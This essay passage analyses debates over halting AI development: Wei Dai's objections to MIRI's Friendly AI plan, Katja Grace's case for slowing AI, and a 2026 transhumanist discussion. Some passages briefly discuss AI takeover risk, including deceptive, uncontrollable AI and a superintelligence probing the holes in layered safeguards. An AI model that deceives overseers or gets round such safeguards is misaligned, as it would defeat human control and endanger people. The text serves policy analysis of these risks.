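Yudkowsky and Soares now want a halt to AI development, followed by human enhancement. Enhancement was already a familiar idea in 2001. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had discussed it in a 1993 essay as one of several routes to the Singularity, and Yudkowsky had considered it at the start of his career but chosen AI instead.

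Yudkowsky gave one of his reasons in the message of 9 December 2002 in which he asked for at least $100 million a year for enhancement. He wrote that humanity was "simply not paying enough attention" to support such projects. The line appears in a comment by a reader called Dynamically_Linked, in the 2008 discussion of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, but the reader was quoting a passage that he told Yudkowsky "you wrote". The sentence before the line explains why the Singularity Institute had "for Artificial Intelligence" in its name, which also fits Yudkowsky much better than a reader of his blog. The reader's own words seem to resume after the line, with a joke that the blog must be Yudkowsky's human enhancement project.

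The reader wanted to know how many earlier decisions Yudkowsky had reconsidered after finding that Friendly AI was harder and more dangerous than he had thought. The reader couldn't tell whether the message came before or after that discovery. If it came after, Yudkowsky had looked at enhancement again and still rejected it for lack of money and attention. If it came before, the message shows only what Yudkowsky thought while he was still too optimistic about AI.

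Either way, his reason was about feasibility, and he applied it unevenly. Humanity wasn't paying attention to Friendly AI either, but he treated that as a problem to solve. He had already co-founded an institute and later spent years gathering a community around it. In 2008 he gave raising $100 million as his example of something hard but far easier than changing world politics. By that standard, a determined group could at least have tried to pay for the first year of enhancement research.

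He had grounds for treating AI and enhancement differently, since a programmer could start work on AI without a laboratory or a regulator's approval. Transhumanist goals can't easily explain the choice, because enhancement is itself a transhumanist goal. If something coloured his judgment, it was probably an attachment to AI in particular, or impatience with enhancement, which might take a generation.

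In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, a commenter who had followed Yudkowsky's work didn't remember a firm rejection. He had thought that Yudkowsky approved of enhancement and just happened to be working on Friendly AI. Between 2011 and 2021, he would have said that his own talents were better suited to Friendly AI too. He now thinks he was mistaken, because almost nobody was working seriously on enhancement. In recent years, when he told people that enhancement needed money and talent, some asked whether MIRI wasn't already working on it.

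Another, less flattering explanation in the discussion was that eugenics makes your grandmother "gasp and frown" and brings no quick benefit to the people who make it happen. The reply was that people did expect this to make enhancement hard to promote, but were plainly wrong. Embarrassment and a mistaken belief that MIRI had the matter under control could both have kept people away from enhancement, whatever they felt about superintelligence.

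### Wei Dai's alternative

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has taken part in these debates for more than two decades, had much the same information as Yudkowsky but reached a different conclusion. In 2004 he suggested that the institute might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and exploring other routes to the Singularity. For example, it could study human cognition and plan for intelligence amplification (human enhancement) once the technology existed.

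He started asking people to delay AI only later, by about 2011. He proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as gifted as von Neumann. People would try to reduce the danger, "for example by attempting to delay all significant AI efforts", until those children were old enough to work on Friendly AI.

This is very close to what Yudkowsky and Soares now propose, and it came about twelve years before MIRI asked for a halt. Wei Dai credits the idea to Vinge's essay and to Shulman's 2009 discussion of "iterated embryo selection", which repeats the selection over several generations of embryos. Justin Shovelain had independently circulated a document arguing for enhancement first, and told Wei Dai that most of the two dozen people he showed it to agreed or nearly agreed.

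The alternative was available, and at least some people found it persuasive. The institute gave it some attention. Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wrote an article on intelligence amplification and Friendly AI that Wei Dai thinks was a reply to the two of them. But Wei Dai also says that Yudkowsky didn't answer many of his posts and comments, which made it more of an "attempted or proxy debate" than a real one.

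Wei Dai's record is good evidence that a person could want a transhuman future in 2011 and still favour delaying AI, but weaker evidence that Yudkowsky misjudged the odds of a delay succeeding. Wei Dai proposed attempting a delay without showing that it would work, and someone who gave it a 5% chance of working could have written the same sentence.

### Five objections to building a Friendly AI

In his 2025 post, Wei Dai revisited the argument about MIRI's plan, as it stood around 2013, to build a Friendly AI powerful enough to alter the world. He expected defenders to say that MIRI couldn't have known in advance how hard alignment was, and that the attempt made sense as long as the problem might be easy. He answered that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, and that people could have seen this at the time.

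One of Wei Dai's objections is that MIRI would have had to rely on untested philosophy. An AI that looks after the whole future needs some account of what is good, and he thinks it reckless to build controversial philosophical ideas into such a machine, especially under a deadline. He said MIRI was "rolling their own metaethics", like a careless programmer who invents his own cipher. A commenter asked whether someone might be right before convincing the profession, and whether academic philosophy might be too broken to deserve deference. The commenter granted, though, that it is much easier to know that other people are wrong than to know that you are right.

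Wei Dai also worries about what he calls illegible safety problems, hidden traps that a small team could easily miss. He points to cryptography, where people have found false assumptions in security proofs years after publication, even though the problem is simpler than alignment and outsiders have every incentive to find the flaws. A commenter replied that experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure, so widespread overconfidence doesn't prove that nobody can know when a design is sound. Wei Dai would have been more comfortable if thousands of first-rate researchers had checked the design over years or decades, but MIRI's plan required speed and secrecy. He had once asked Yudkowsky how anyone would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team.

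Wei Dai's next objection is that success would have given a few people enormous power. He first described the plan as building an AI "to take over the world". Habryka protested that trying to do that is very different from advising whoever is about to build a very powerful AI to use it to end the danger, and Wei Dai changed the wording to "world-altering". Another commenter, jessicata, pointed out that MIRI itself had admitted, in its account of a limited AI, that such an AI might tempt the people using it for as long as they had it.

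He also objected that MIRI would have been imposing a grave risk on people who had never agreed to it. One commenter agreed that this was serious but said he might still tell a team to go ahead if it really had a safe design. He thought that no one should build general AI, but that it may be right to build a safe one first if someone is certain to build one anyway. Wei Dai rejected even that, because people tend to think of themselves as careful and of others as reckless. He couldn't recall anyone at MIRI saying in those years that no one should build general AI.

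Wei Dai's remaining objection is to the plan's effect on everyone else. He thinks the plan helped start the race to build AI and made it very difficult for people calling for a pause or stop to attract attention and resources.

Byrnes gave a general reply that he described as about 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. He had always understood the case for MIRI's plan to be that it was very bad and every other plan was worse. Listing the plan's faults can't answer that case without comparing it to an alternative. He thought that untested philosophy, hidden problems, concentrated power and a lack of consent would trouble any project that built superintelligence, including a large international one. If such a project waited for the world to agree, someone else would build superintelligence first. He didn't think Wei Dai's alternative was much better, because he expected extra geniuses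 to speed up dangerous AI along with alignment.

Byrnes is right that the faults must be compared, but his reply assumes that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone does. The origin of that very judgment is in doubt. If a long halt was possible, the faults Wei Dai listed were reasons to prefer it, and anyone could have weighed them in 2013 without knowing how alignment research would turn out.

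Wei Dai himself blames overconfidence more than transhumanist hopes. He cites Yudkowsky's claim to have solved metaethics and Yudkowsky's statement that he wouldn't "flinch from" trying to solve every philosophical problem of Friendly AI alone. Dai thinks the world was lucky that Yudkowsky's designs were nowhere near working, because otherwise MIRI might well have destroyed it. He also says Yudkowsky's willingness to change his mind puts him above at least 99% of people, though the change sometimes came only after years of damaging delay.

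Habryka answered the charge of overconfidence by quoting Yudkowsky's 2008 admission that enhancement might prove easier and safer than Friendly AI. Yudkowsky sounds fairly modest there about which route was best, but the quote doesn't settle whether he overestimated his ability to complete the route he chose.

### Whether the plan drowned out calls to stop

A commenter thought it "isn't implausible" that MIRI had made calls for a pause less likely to be heard, but asked Wei Dai for examples. If Wei Dai is right, the community's long-standing agreement that nobody could stop AI is weak evidence for that claim, because many people were deferring to Yudkowsky.

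Byrnes had already distinguished Yudkowsky's attempt to build a Friendly AI from his loud publicity about how important superintelligence would be. Shane Legg reportedly first came across the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. Byrnes doubted that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI, because they probably expected MIRI to fail. The publicity, rather than the attempt to build a Friendly AI, may have sped up the race, and in 2004 Wei Dai had himself asked for more publicity about the dangers.

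Most of the evidence for drowning out concerns enhancement. Wei Dai thought Shovelain's effort was gathering support, and then heard no more of it. He would find it "rather surprising" if this had nothing to do with Yudkowsky's insistence on building Friendly AI directly, but he admits he has no direct evidence and didn't belong to any of the groups that met in person.

Some recollections suggest how people came to dismiss a halt. One commenter entered the field after reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written by about 2011. He remembers believing that AI research was accelerating and "we can't stop this", so researchers had to work out how to build a minimal AI that could shut down AI research. He now sees many flaws in this reasoning and doesn't know why he believed it. Jessicata recalled that people at MIRI thought any pivotal act would require an aligned AI. Habryka now describes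 an international ban as itself a pivotal act.

These memories fit the idea that people inherited a judgment without examining it. But none of them involves a pause proposal that failed because funders or researchers preferred MIRI's plan, and Wei Dai's claim needs examples of that kind to support it.

### Why so few people considered slowing down

Three months before Yudkowsky's article in TIME, Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, gave a fuller account of the community's silence. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) makes fun of people who spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike machine that will save the world. When they give up and somebody suggests stopping the dangerous machine instead, they answer that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they aren't delusional.

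Her serious complaint was that people applied "different standards of ambition" to alignment and to slowing AI. They were enthusiastic about tackling enormous difficulties in alignment, but took the difficulties of slowing AI as a reason to drop the subject. She thought people's first guess should be that some efforts to slow AI were worth making, and that they should think for a decent while before rejecting the idea, though she didn't claim that slowing AI would work.

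Grace had been collecting the reasons people gave her. Several closely resemble Yudkowsky's arguments of 2001:

- A slowdown would mainly restrain careful developers and let reckless ones win.
- Regulators wouldn't understand the technology.
- Advanced AI would reduce other risks of extinction.
- Safety research might work best shortly before anyone could build dangerous AI, so early delay would gain little.

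Others reflected how the field had changed since then. Many people working on safety had friends in the AI companies, and feared that asking for a slowdown would look like a betrayal. Grace cites Yudkowsky and Byrnes for versions of this worry. She replies that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that objecting to their work wouldn't violate their rights, because they have no right to endanger the world.

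She also lists motives that she thinks people would be less willing to defend. Some hoped to see superintelligence in their lifetimes and found it painful to imagine dying "on the cusp of a utopian eternity". Some were grateful for what technology had done and disliked siding with the Luddites. Others found the science fascinating or wanted to avoid conflict.

The hope of living to see utopia could colour a judgment of feasibility, and Grace says that such motives had come up in conversation or seemed to be at work. Her account is useful evidence, but she didn't count how many people had these motives or say that Yudkowsky was one of them. She also suspects that, even without such a motive, people treat any force above zero as irresistible, so they count a halt that can't last for ever as no time at all and call a rule worthless if it would miss one project. Yudkowsky's claim that a ban would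 fail even if 99% of the world obeyed it may be an example, although he had an argument for it.

In December 2022, Grace had nearly the same facts as Yudkowsky had when he wrote "AGI Ruin" that June. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, but most of the public response that surprised MIRI had not happened yet. She already thought that convincing people was easier than her colleagues believed. A makeup artist had given her a long rant on the dangers of advanced AI, and a survey had found that the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%. Encounters with strangers are weak evidence about governments, but they do show that a person could doubt the community's pessimism before the events of 2023.

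### When racing makes sense

Grace also examined the claim that a rival who is racing leaves everyone else no choice. She imagined two sides that each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other's 10 units. But if anyone builds, there is some chance, *p*, that everything is destroyed and both sides lose their 10 units. Her numbers give these average results for one side:

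| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

If *p* is below 45%, each side does better by building, no matter what the other does, which is an ordinary arms race. If *p* is above 90%, neither side should ever build. Between 45% and 90%, each side should do what the other does, so two sides that trusted each other could both hold back. Grace worked through the case of 50%, where building alone gives −1 and building together gives −6.

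She invented the payoffs, so the exact boundaries mean little, but the best choice in the game depends heavily on the estimate of risk. Both sides should build at the 20% risk that Yudkowsky used as an illustration in 2001, and neither should at the near-certain doom that MIRI's leaders now expect. If his hopes made him underestimate *p*, they could have made restraint look pointless without affecting his view of governments.

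Intuition can also mislead people who are confident that they should race. In another of Grace's models, an unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a further 7% chance of permanently leaving the world in a mediocre state. A careful developer faces a rival who spends nothing on safety but gets half the benefit of the careful developer's safety work. On her assumptions, the careful developer should put everything into safety and let the rival win, because a somewhat safer AI built by the rival is better than an unsafe one built by the careful developer. Grace doesn't put much trust in this model either, but she uses it to argue that people should do the calculation before they conclude that they have to race.

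### Precedents for restraint

People who thought of slowing a technology as radical had, in Grace's view, overlooked how often societies do it. She lists technologies that seemed valuable and that people nevertheless held back for reasons of safety or ethics. Many of her examples were available when Yudkowsky replied to Joy and Leitl:

| Example | Available in 2001? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
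| Recombinant DNA | Yes. Researchers agreed on a moratorium in 1974 and met at Asilomar in 1975 to write guidelines. | Scientists can stop, agree on precautions and then resume. |
| Nuclear and biological weapons | Yes. The main treaties date from 1968 and 1972. | Governments can limit the spread of a weapon, though some cheat. |
| Strep A vaccines | Yes. The FDA banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. | One regulator can hold up research for decades, even with 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. |
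| Nuclear power | Yes | Public fear can slow a profitable industry. |
| Human cloning | Yes, but recent. Scientists had announced the first cloned sheep in 1997. | Different countries can reach similar limits on their own. |
| Gene-edited babies | No. The Chinese case became public in 2018. | A taboo can hold widely and still fail once. |
| Covid vaccine trials | No | Governments may insist on testing even in an emergency. |

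Other items on her list, such as fracking and gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population), became prominent mostly after 2001.

Grace adds the case of penicillin, which nobody was trying to hold back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Yudkowsky's jibe about Luddites and penicillin overlooked this eleven-year delay, which happened without any opposition to the drug. Even an immensely valuable technology doesn't always arrive as soon as it could, which is some reason to doubt that economic pressure would overwhelm any attempt at delay.

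These precedents don't refute what he told Joy, because most of them show only that people can delay a technology or make it rare, which isn't enough for relinquishment.

Precedents such as Asilomar bear much more on Yudkowsky's answer to Leitl, who had asked only for a delay until people were ready. Asilomar was a small example of such a delay, and it was already 26 years old. Yudkowsky could have argued that a similar delay wouldn't work for AI, because the Asilomar researchers were few, knew one another, and were doing experiments far easier to make safe than a superintelligence. But he would have needed to make that argument before treating a delay as almost hopeless.

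Nuclear weapons are the most awkward case for him, because he did discuss them. He favoured stopping their proliferation, so he evidently thought partial restraint was worth having, even though it had already failed several times. When he answered Joy, he asked more of a ban on AI because he believed one failure would be fatal. But Leitl was asking for time, and governments had been delaying the spread of nuclear weapons for more than thirty years.

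## People with the same goals who reject a halt

Transhumanists have disagreed about a halt, so their goals alone don't decide what they think of it. In 2001, Leitl wanted to wait and Yudkowsky refused. Yudkowsky now wants to wait, but some of the people who were on the Extropians list with him around 2000 refuse to.

On 9 January 2026, he discussed AI online with three of them: Max More, a philosopher who founded the modern transhumanist movement; Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and Oxford researcher who has long promoted brain emulation; and Natasha Vita-More, a futurist who wants people to merge with AI. Vita-More (2025) announced the event in *AI and Human Change* as an unscripted talk between longtime friends "with different views". She had picked people who disagreed, so their split doesn't tell us how transhumanists in general divide. But one transhumanist on each side is enough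 to refute the claim that transhumanist goals determine whether someone supports a halt.

The fullest written account of the discussion, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), is an unsigned summary. Giulio Prisco, another veteran of the mailing list, wrote Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) and places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp". The two accounts of the speakers' arguments are broadly consistent, though Prisco's makes Yudkowsky sound more doubtful about enhancing human minds.

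According to Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky had "some hope" for enhancement, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether making them smarter has changed that. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would alter one of themselves, watch what happened, and move carefully toward superintelligence. Sandberg has wanted brain emulation for years, so he and Yudkowsky still share at least that hope.

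Yudkowsky told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". If he is right, people with the same values can disagree about a halt because they expect different outcomes, and his own refusal in 2001 could also have been based on his predictions.

### More's argument from aging and coercion

More's case against a halt has four steps:

1. Everyone now alive is dying of aging.
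2. General AI might prevent that, so blocking it would cost lives.
3. A worldwide ban would need so much control from above that it would amount to a global authoritarian regime, which is itself an existential threat to human freedom.
4. A halt would therefore cost more than it saves.

The conclusion follows only if AI is fairly unlikely to kill everyone, which More believes. He found the scenarios in Yudkowsky and Soares's book compelling as stories, but thought their outcome was decided in advance. He asked why several AIs, trained differently and under different pressures, would all turn against people, and why none would make trade-offs or settle for a result that was good enough.

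In a 2023 essay, More borrowed a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe from the writer Rohit Krishnan, including that the AI be deceptive, uncontrollable and able to improve itself. If all eight must hold, their probabilities multiply. For example, eight independent conditions with a 70% chance each give a risk of about 6%, and at 50% each the risk is 0.4%. The futurist David Wood disagreed in *The rise of AI* (2023), pointing out that AI can fail catastrophically in many ways, such as through a design flaw, a hack or an unforeseen clash with other AIs, and that each adds to the total risk. Five independent ways with a 5% chance each would give a total of about 23%.

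In a comment, More replied that multiplying had made him uneasy too, so his essay listed obstacles to disaster without multiplying them. He thought such a list mostly suited the scenario in which a superintelligence exterminates humanity, and he agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks. Multiplying as if the conditions were independent gives too low a figure if they tend to occur together. They probably do, since an AI that can improve itself, for example, is more likely to become uncontrollable.

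The step about aging is weaker than it looks, because More doesn't expect much from AI soon. Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More doubts present kinds of AI will lead to superintelligence or solve aging in the immediate future. If he is right, a halt starting now would cause few deaths in its early years, since no cure was about to arrive. The danger would also be further off, so this forecast is not an argument for a halt, but it reduces the harm that More can blame on one. He also recommends biostasis, his name for cryonics, as a "Plan A" in case medical breakthroughs come too late. Biostasis preserves people after death in the hope that someone can revive them. If it works, people preserved during a halt could still be revived, although very few people have arranged it.

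More's argument also depends on general AI curing aging much faster than the alternatives would. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to prevent general AI, disputes this. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people can develop the beneficial technologies with narrower or less independent AI tools. Yudkowsky considered a similar exception in TIME, for AI trained only on biology. If such tools could end aging almost as quickly, More would lose most of his reason to oppose a halt that permitted them.

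The step about coercion depends on what a ban would require. The draft by MIRI's technical governance team would leave ordinary home computers alone, but it would forbid some research and have governments monitor the people able to do it. This is much more intrusive than most arms treaties but far from a world dictatorship. Sandberg thought treaties had more power than people suppose, even the "boring" hundred-page ones. But he also warned that AI is becoming smaller and more efficient, which makes it harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. More's objection therefore gets stronger the longer a halt lasts, because inspectors would have to watch more and more people.

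More does not object to every delay. In his reply to Wood, he said that the measures in his essay would slow AI compared with doing nothing. He wanted courts to hold the makers and users of AI liable for harm, and supported product recalls and insurance. He opposed a central department of AI because he thought such agencies follow their own incentives or come to serve the industries they regulate, and he gave American nuclear regulation as an example.

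Liability depends on someone surviving to sue, so it does little about extinction. Wood would let people learn by trial and error when a failure would only cause local "harm", but not when it could cause global "ruin". He shares More's hopes and expects advanced AI to bring "sustainable superabundance" if people act wisely. Like More, he doesn't want to stop all development, but he would accept stricter regulation than More to reach that future. Transhumanists who reject a halt therefore disagree about how much restraint they want.

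### Yudkowsky's reply and Sandberg's middle position

Yudkowsky's forecast already answers the argument from aging, because a superintelligence that kills everyone can't save anyone from old age. He said this would happen with any "black-box" superintelligence, meaning one whose makers can't see how it works, and not just with today's language models. He had once hoped that people would design a Friendly AI from scratch and understand it, but after watching how people handled black-box systems, he had become much more pessimistic about that approach too.

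More had suggested that AIs with varied aims might compromise with people. Yudkowsky replied that something with a thousand objectives, "none of which is friendly to you", would treat you as badly as something with one. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many different things but isn't going to give you a billion dollars. This is a good reply to the idea that complicated goals are enough to make an AI safe, but it doesn't show that none of the AI's objectives would be friendly, which More doubted.

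Sandberg took the risk seriously but thought approximate safety might be enough. He favoured the "Swiss cheese" model of stacking several imperfect safeguards so that a failure gets through only where their holes line up. Four independent safeguards that each stop 90% of failures would together let through only one in 10,000. The model works well for accidents, but a superintelligence might look for the holes, and then the safeguards would no longer be independent.

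Yudkowsky compared interpretability, the attempt to read an AI's thoughts from its internal workings, to playing a clever game against an alien whose mind you can read, but who is smarter than you and still getting smarter. Sandberg admitted that the "Swiss cheese" approach of layering imperfect safeguards would fail eventually, but he wanted to know whether people could add enough layers in practice.

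He also thought different threats need different kinds of protection. Nuclear weapons need control from above, while antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep computer viruses in check without it. He suggested that AI might fall somewhere in between. He doesn't endorse or reject a halt in either account, and his position doesn't commit him to either. Someone could value layers of safeguards and still want a halt until there are more of them.

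Vita-More also challenged Yudkowsky's certainty. In her Human+ AI Project, she argues that his metaphors make a possible outcome seem inevitable. She objects that his "paperclip maximizer", an AI that destroys everything to make paper clips, assumes rigid goals and ignores the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. In the discussion, she wanted people to give weight to an AI's preferences, as they do with each other's in any lasting relationship. If AIs do have preferences that deserve weight, we should consider them when deciding how to build AIs, but we still wouldn't know whether those AIs would leave people alive.

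She then asked Yudkowsky what he would do about people who broke an agreement. He imagined the United States and China agreeing not to build superintelligence and North Korea building it anyway. The two powers would then bomb North Korea's data centers with conventional weapons, because they are "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". Prisco reports that Yudkowsky would call this a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

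More sees coercion as a reason to reject a ban, while Yudkowsky accepts it as part of the price.

### Facts and weights

Several of these disagreements are factual. The four disagree about how likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone and whether partial alignment with layers of safeguards would prevent it. More and Aguirre disagree about how much curing aging depends on general AI. The question of how much control a ban would need is also at least partly factual. Better evidence could settle some of these points, though evidence that a superintelligence is lethal might come too late to use.

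Other disagreements would remain even if everyone made the same forecasts. One is how much to weigh people now alive against people who might live later. By the earlier estimate, about 27% of the people alive at the start of a thirty-year halt would die before it ended. Suppose that the halt is certain to work, that it removes the risk from AI completely, and that a safe superintelligence would end death. Leaving coercion aside, the best policy would then be:

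| Chance that AI kills everyone without a halt | If only people now alive count | If all future people count equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Go ahead | Halt |
| 20% | Go ahead | Halt |
| 95% | Halt | Halt |

Someone who puts the risk near 95%, as Yudkowsky roughly does, should choose a halt under either weighting. From his side, the dispute with More looks purely factual, because changing the weights wouldn't change his answer. At the lower risks, the weights decide the answer. If More accepts a risk of, say, 2% (an illustration, not a figure he gave) for the sake of people now dying of aging, he is relying on both his forecast and a judgment about whose lives count. The weights can therefore decide one person's answer without affecting another's, so Yudkowsky's description of the dispute is only half right.

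More could care equally about future people and still reject a halt if he thinks a ban might lead to a permanent world tyranny. In this example, where the risk from AI is 2%, a 3% chance of tyranny would be enough if he considers it as bad as extinction. If he considers it half as bad, the chance would have to be above 4%. His decision therefore depends on both a factual estimate of how likely tyranny is and a value judgment about how bad it is compared with extinction.

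Mark Miller, a senior fellow at Foresight, seems to give even more weight to this danger. He and Yudkowsky have similar long-term goals, according to a summary of their four-hour conversation reposted by Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*. Miller argues that a pause would make it more likely that a single superintelligence dominates the world, which he considers the greatest danger. Yudkowsky wants a treaty because he fears that *any* superintelligence would kill everyone. If Miller expected that too, he would have little reason to prefer several superintelligences to one.

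More and Yudkowsky also disagree about who has to prove their case. More's proactionary principle, according to Wikipedia's *Proactionary principle*, places the burden of proof on those who propose a restriction and counts any benefits lost to the restriction against it. Yudkowsky would place the burden on anyone who wants to build a superintelligence. When the evidence is poor, a rule like this can decide the policy by itself, and people choose the rule partly according to which mistake they would find harder to accept.

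Judgments of this kind can be mistaken for judgments of feasibility. When people say a halt is impossible, they may mean that nothing could enforce it, or that nothing they would be willing to do could. In a post from late 2025, which Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts* summarises, More argued that the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, was a poor precedent for pausing AI because it dealt with something small and controllable, while AI is global and diffuse. This is a factual claim about enforcement, and MIRI would answer that advanced chips come from very few factories. His claim that only authoritarian control could stop AI is different, because someone willing to accept that control could conclude a halt is feasible.

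Yudkowsky's 2001 writing may have the same ambiguity. He was then a libertarian who distrusted regulators, so he may have ruled out some ways of enforcing a halt before considering whether they would work. In the 2026 discussion, he said that controlling AI and biotechnology might take more coercion than anyone was comfortable with. He may have kept the same hopes for a transhuman future but become more willing to use force to protect them. But a person who comes to expect extinction will accept harsher measures even if he dislikes coercion as much as ever, and Yudkowsky's remarks don't show which explanation is right.

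We also can't determine whether the earlier refusal was about feasibility or values by comparing Yudkowsky with More. They differ in their forecasts, their politics and probably much else, so we can't isolate the effect of any one difference. The comparison also relies on what people said in 2026, after decades in which all of them could have changed their minds. It does show that Yudkowsky could have kept his transhumanist goals without keeping the same view of how much delay and coercion those goals were worth.

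### Supporters who are not transhumanists

Many people who fear AI also believe it would be tragic never to build general AI. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on an interview with Nick Bostrom, treats that view as common among the people its author knows who worry about extinction. But a person can support a halt without sharing that view.

Aguirre wants to "close the gates" to AI that combines great independence, broad abilities and high intelligence. He thinks any one of these may be acceptable, but the combination would let AI replace people altogether. He proposes hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, strict liability for the most dangerous systems and, eventually, international agreements. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. These measures have a lot in common with MIRI's.

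Aguirre's reasons are quite different, though. MIRI mainly fears that a superintelligence would be misaligned, while he thinks many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment. A few companies could absorb most of the economy, rival states could go to war over the technology, and people could lose control of their civilization to what he calls a "replacement species". He might therefore oppose building a superintelligence that More would trust.

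Aguirre also lists human bioengineering and eugenics among the things humanity has chosen to limit, and he approves of such limits. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, want to end a halt by enhancing human intelligence. Aguirre is open to building more powerful systems later, perhaps even "wise and powerful benefactors", but only once people have the scientific understanding and governance to do so safely. He wants humanity as a whole to make that decision.

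H.F., the Effective Altruism Forum contributor who wanted people to accept the human condition, went further and held that a permanent stop would not be a tragedy. H.F. therefore did not see the deaths from aging that trouble More as a reason to end one.

Aguirre and H.F. are only two cases, so they don't show how many of a halt's supporters share their outlook. But they do show that supporting a halt isn't evidence of transhumanist goals, just as More's opposition shows that having those goals doesn't guarantee support. Yudkowsky could work with both of them to get a halt, but they would disagree about when it should end. H.F. would be content if it never ended, and Aguirre would want the world's consent to a superintelligence even if Yudkowsky's enhanced researchers had proved it safe.
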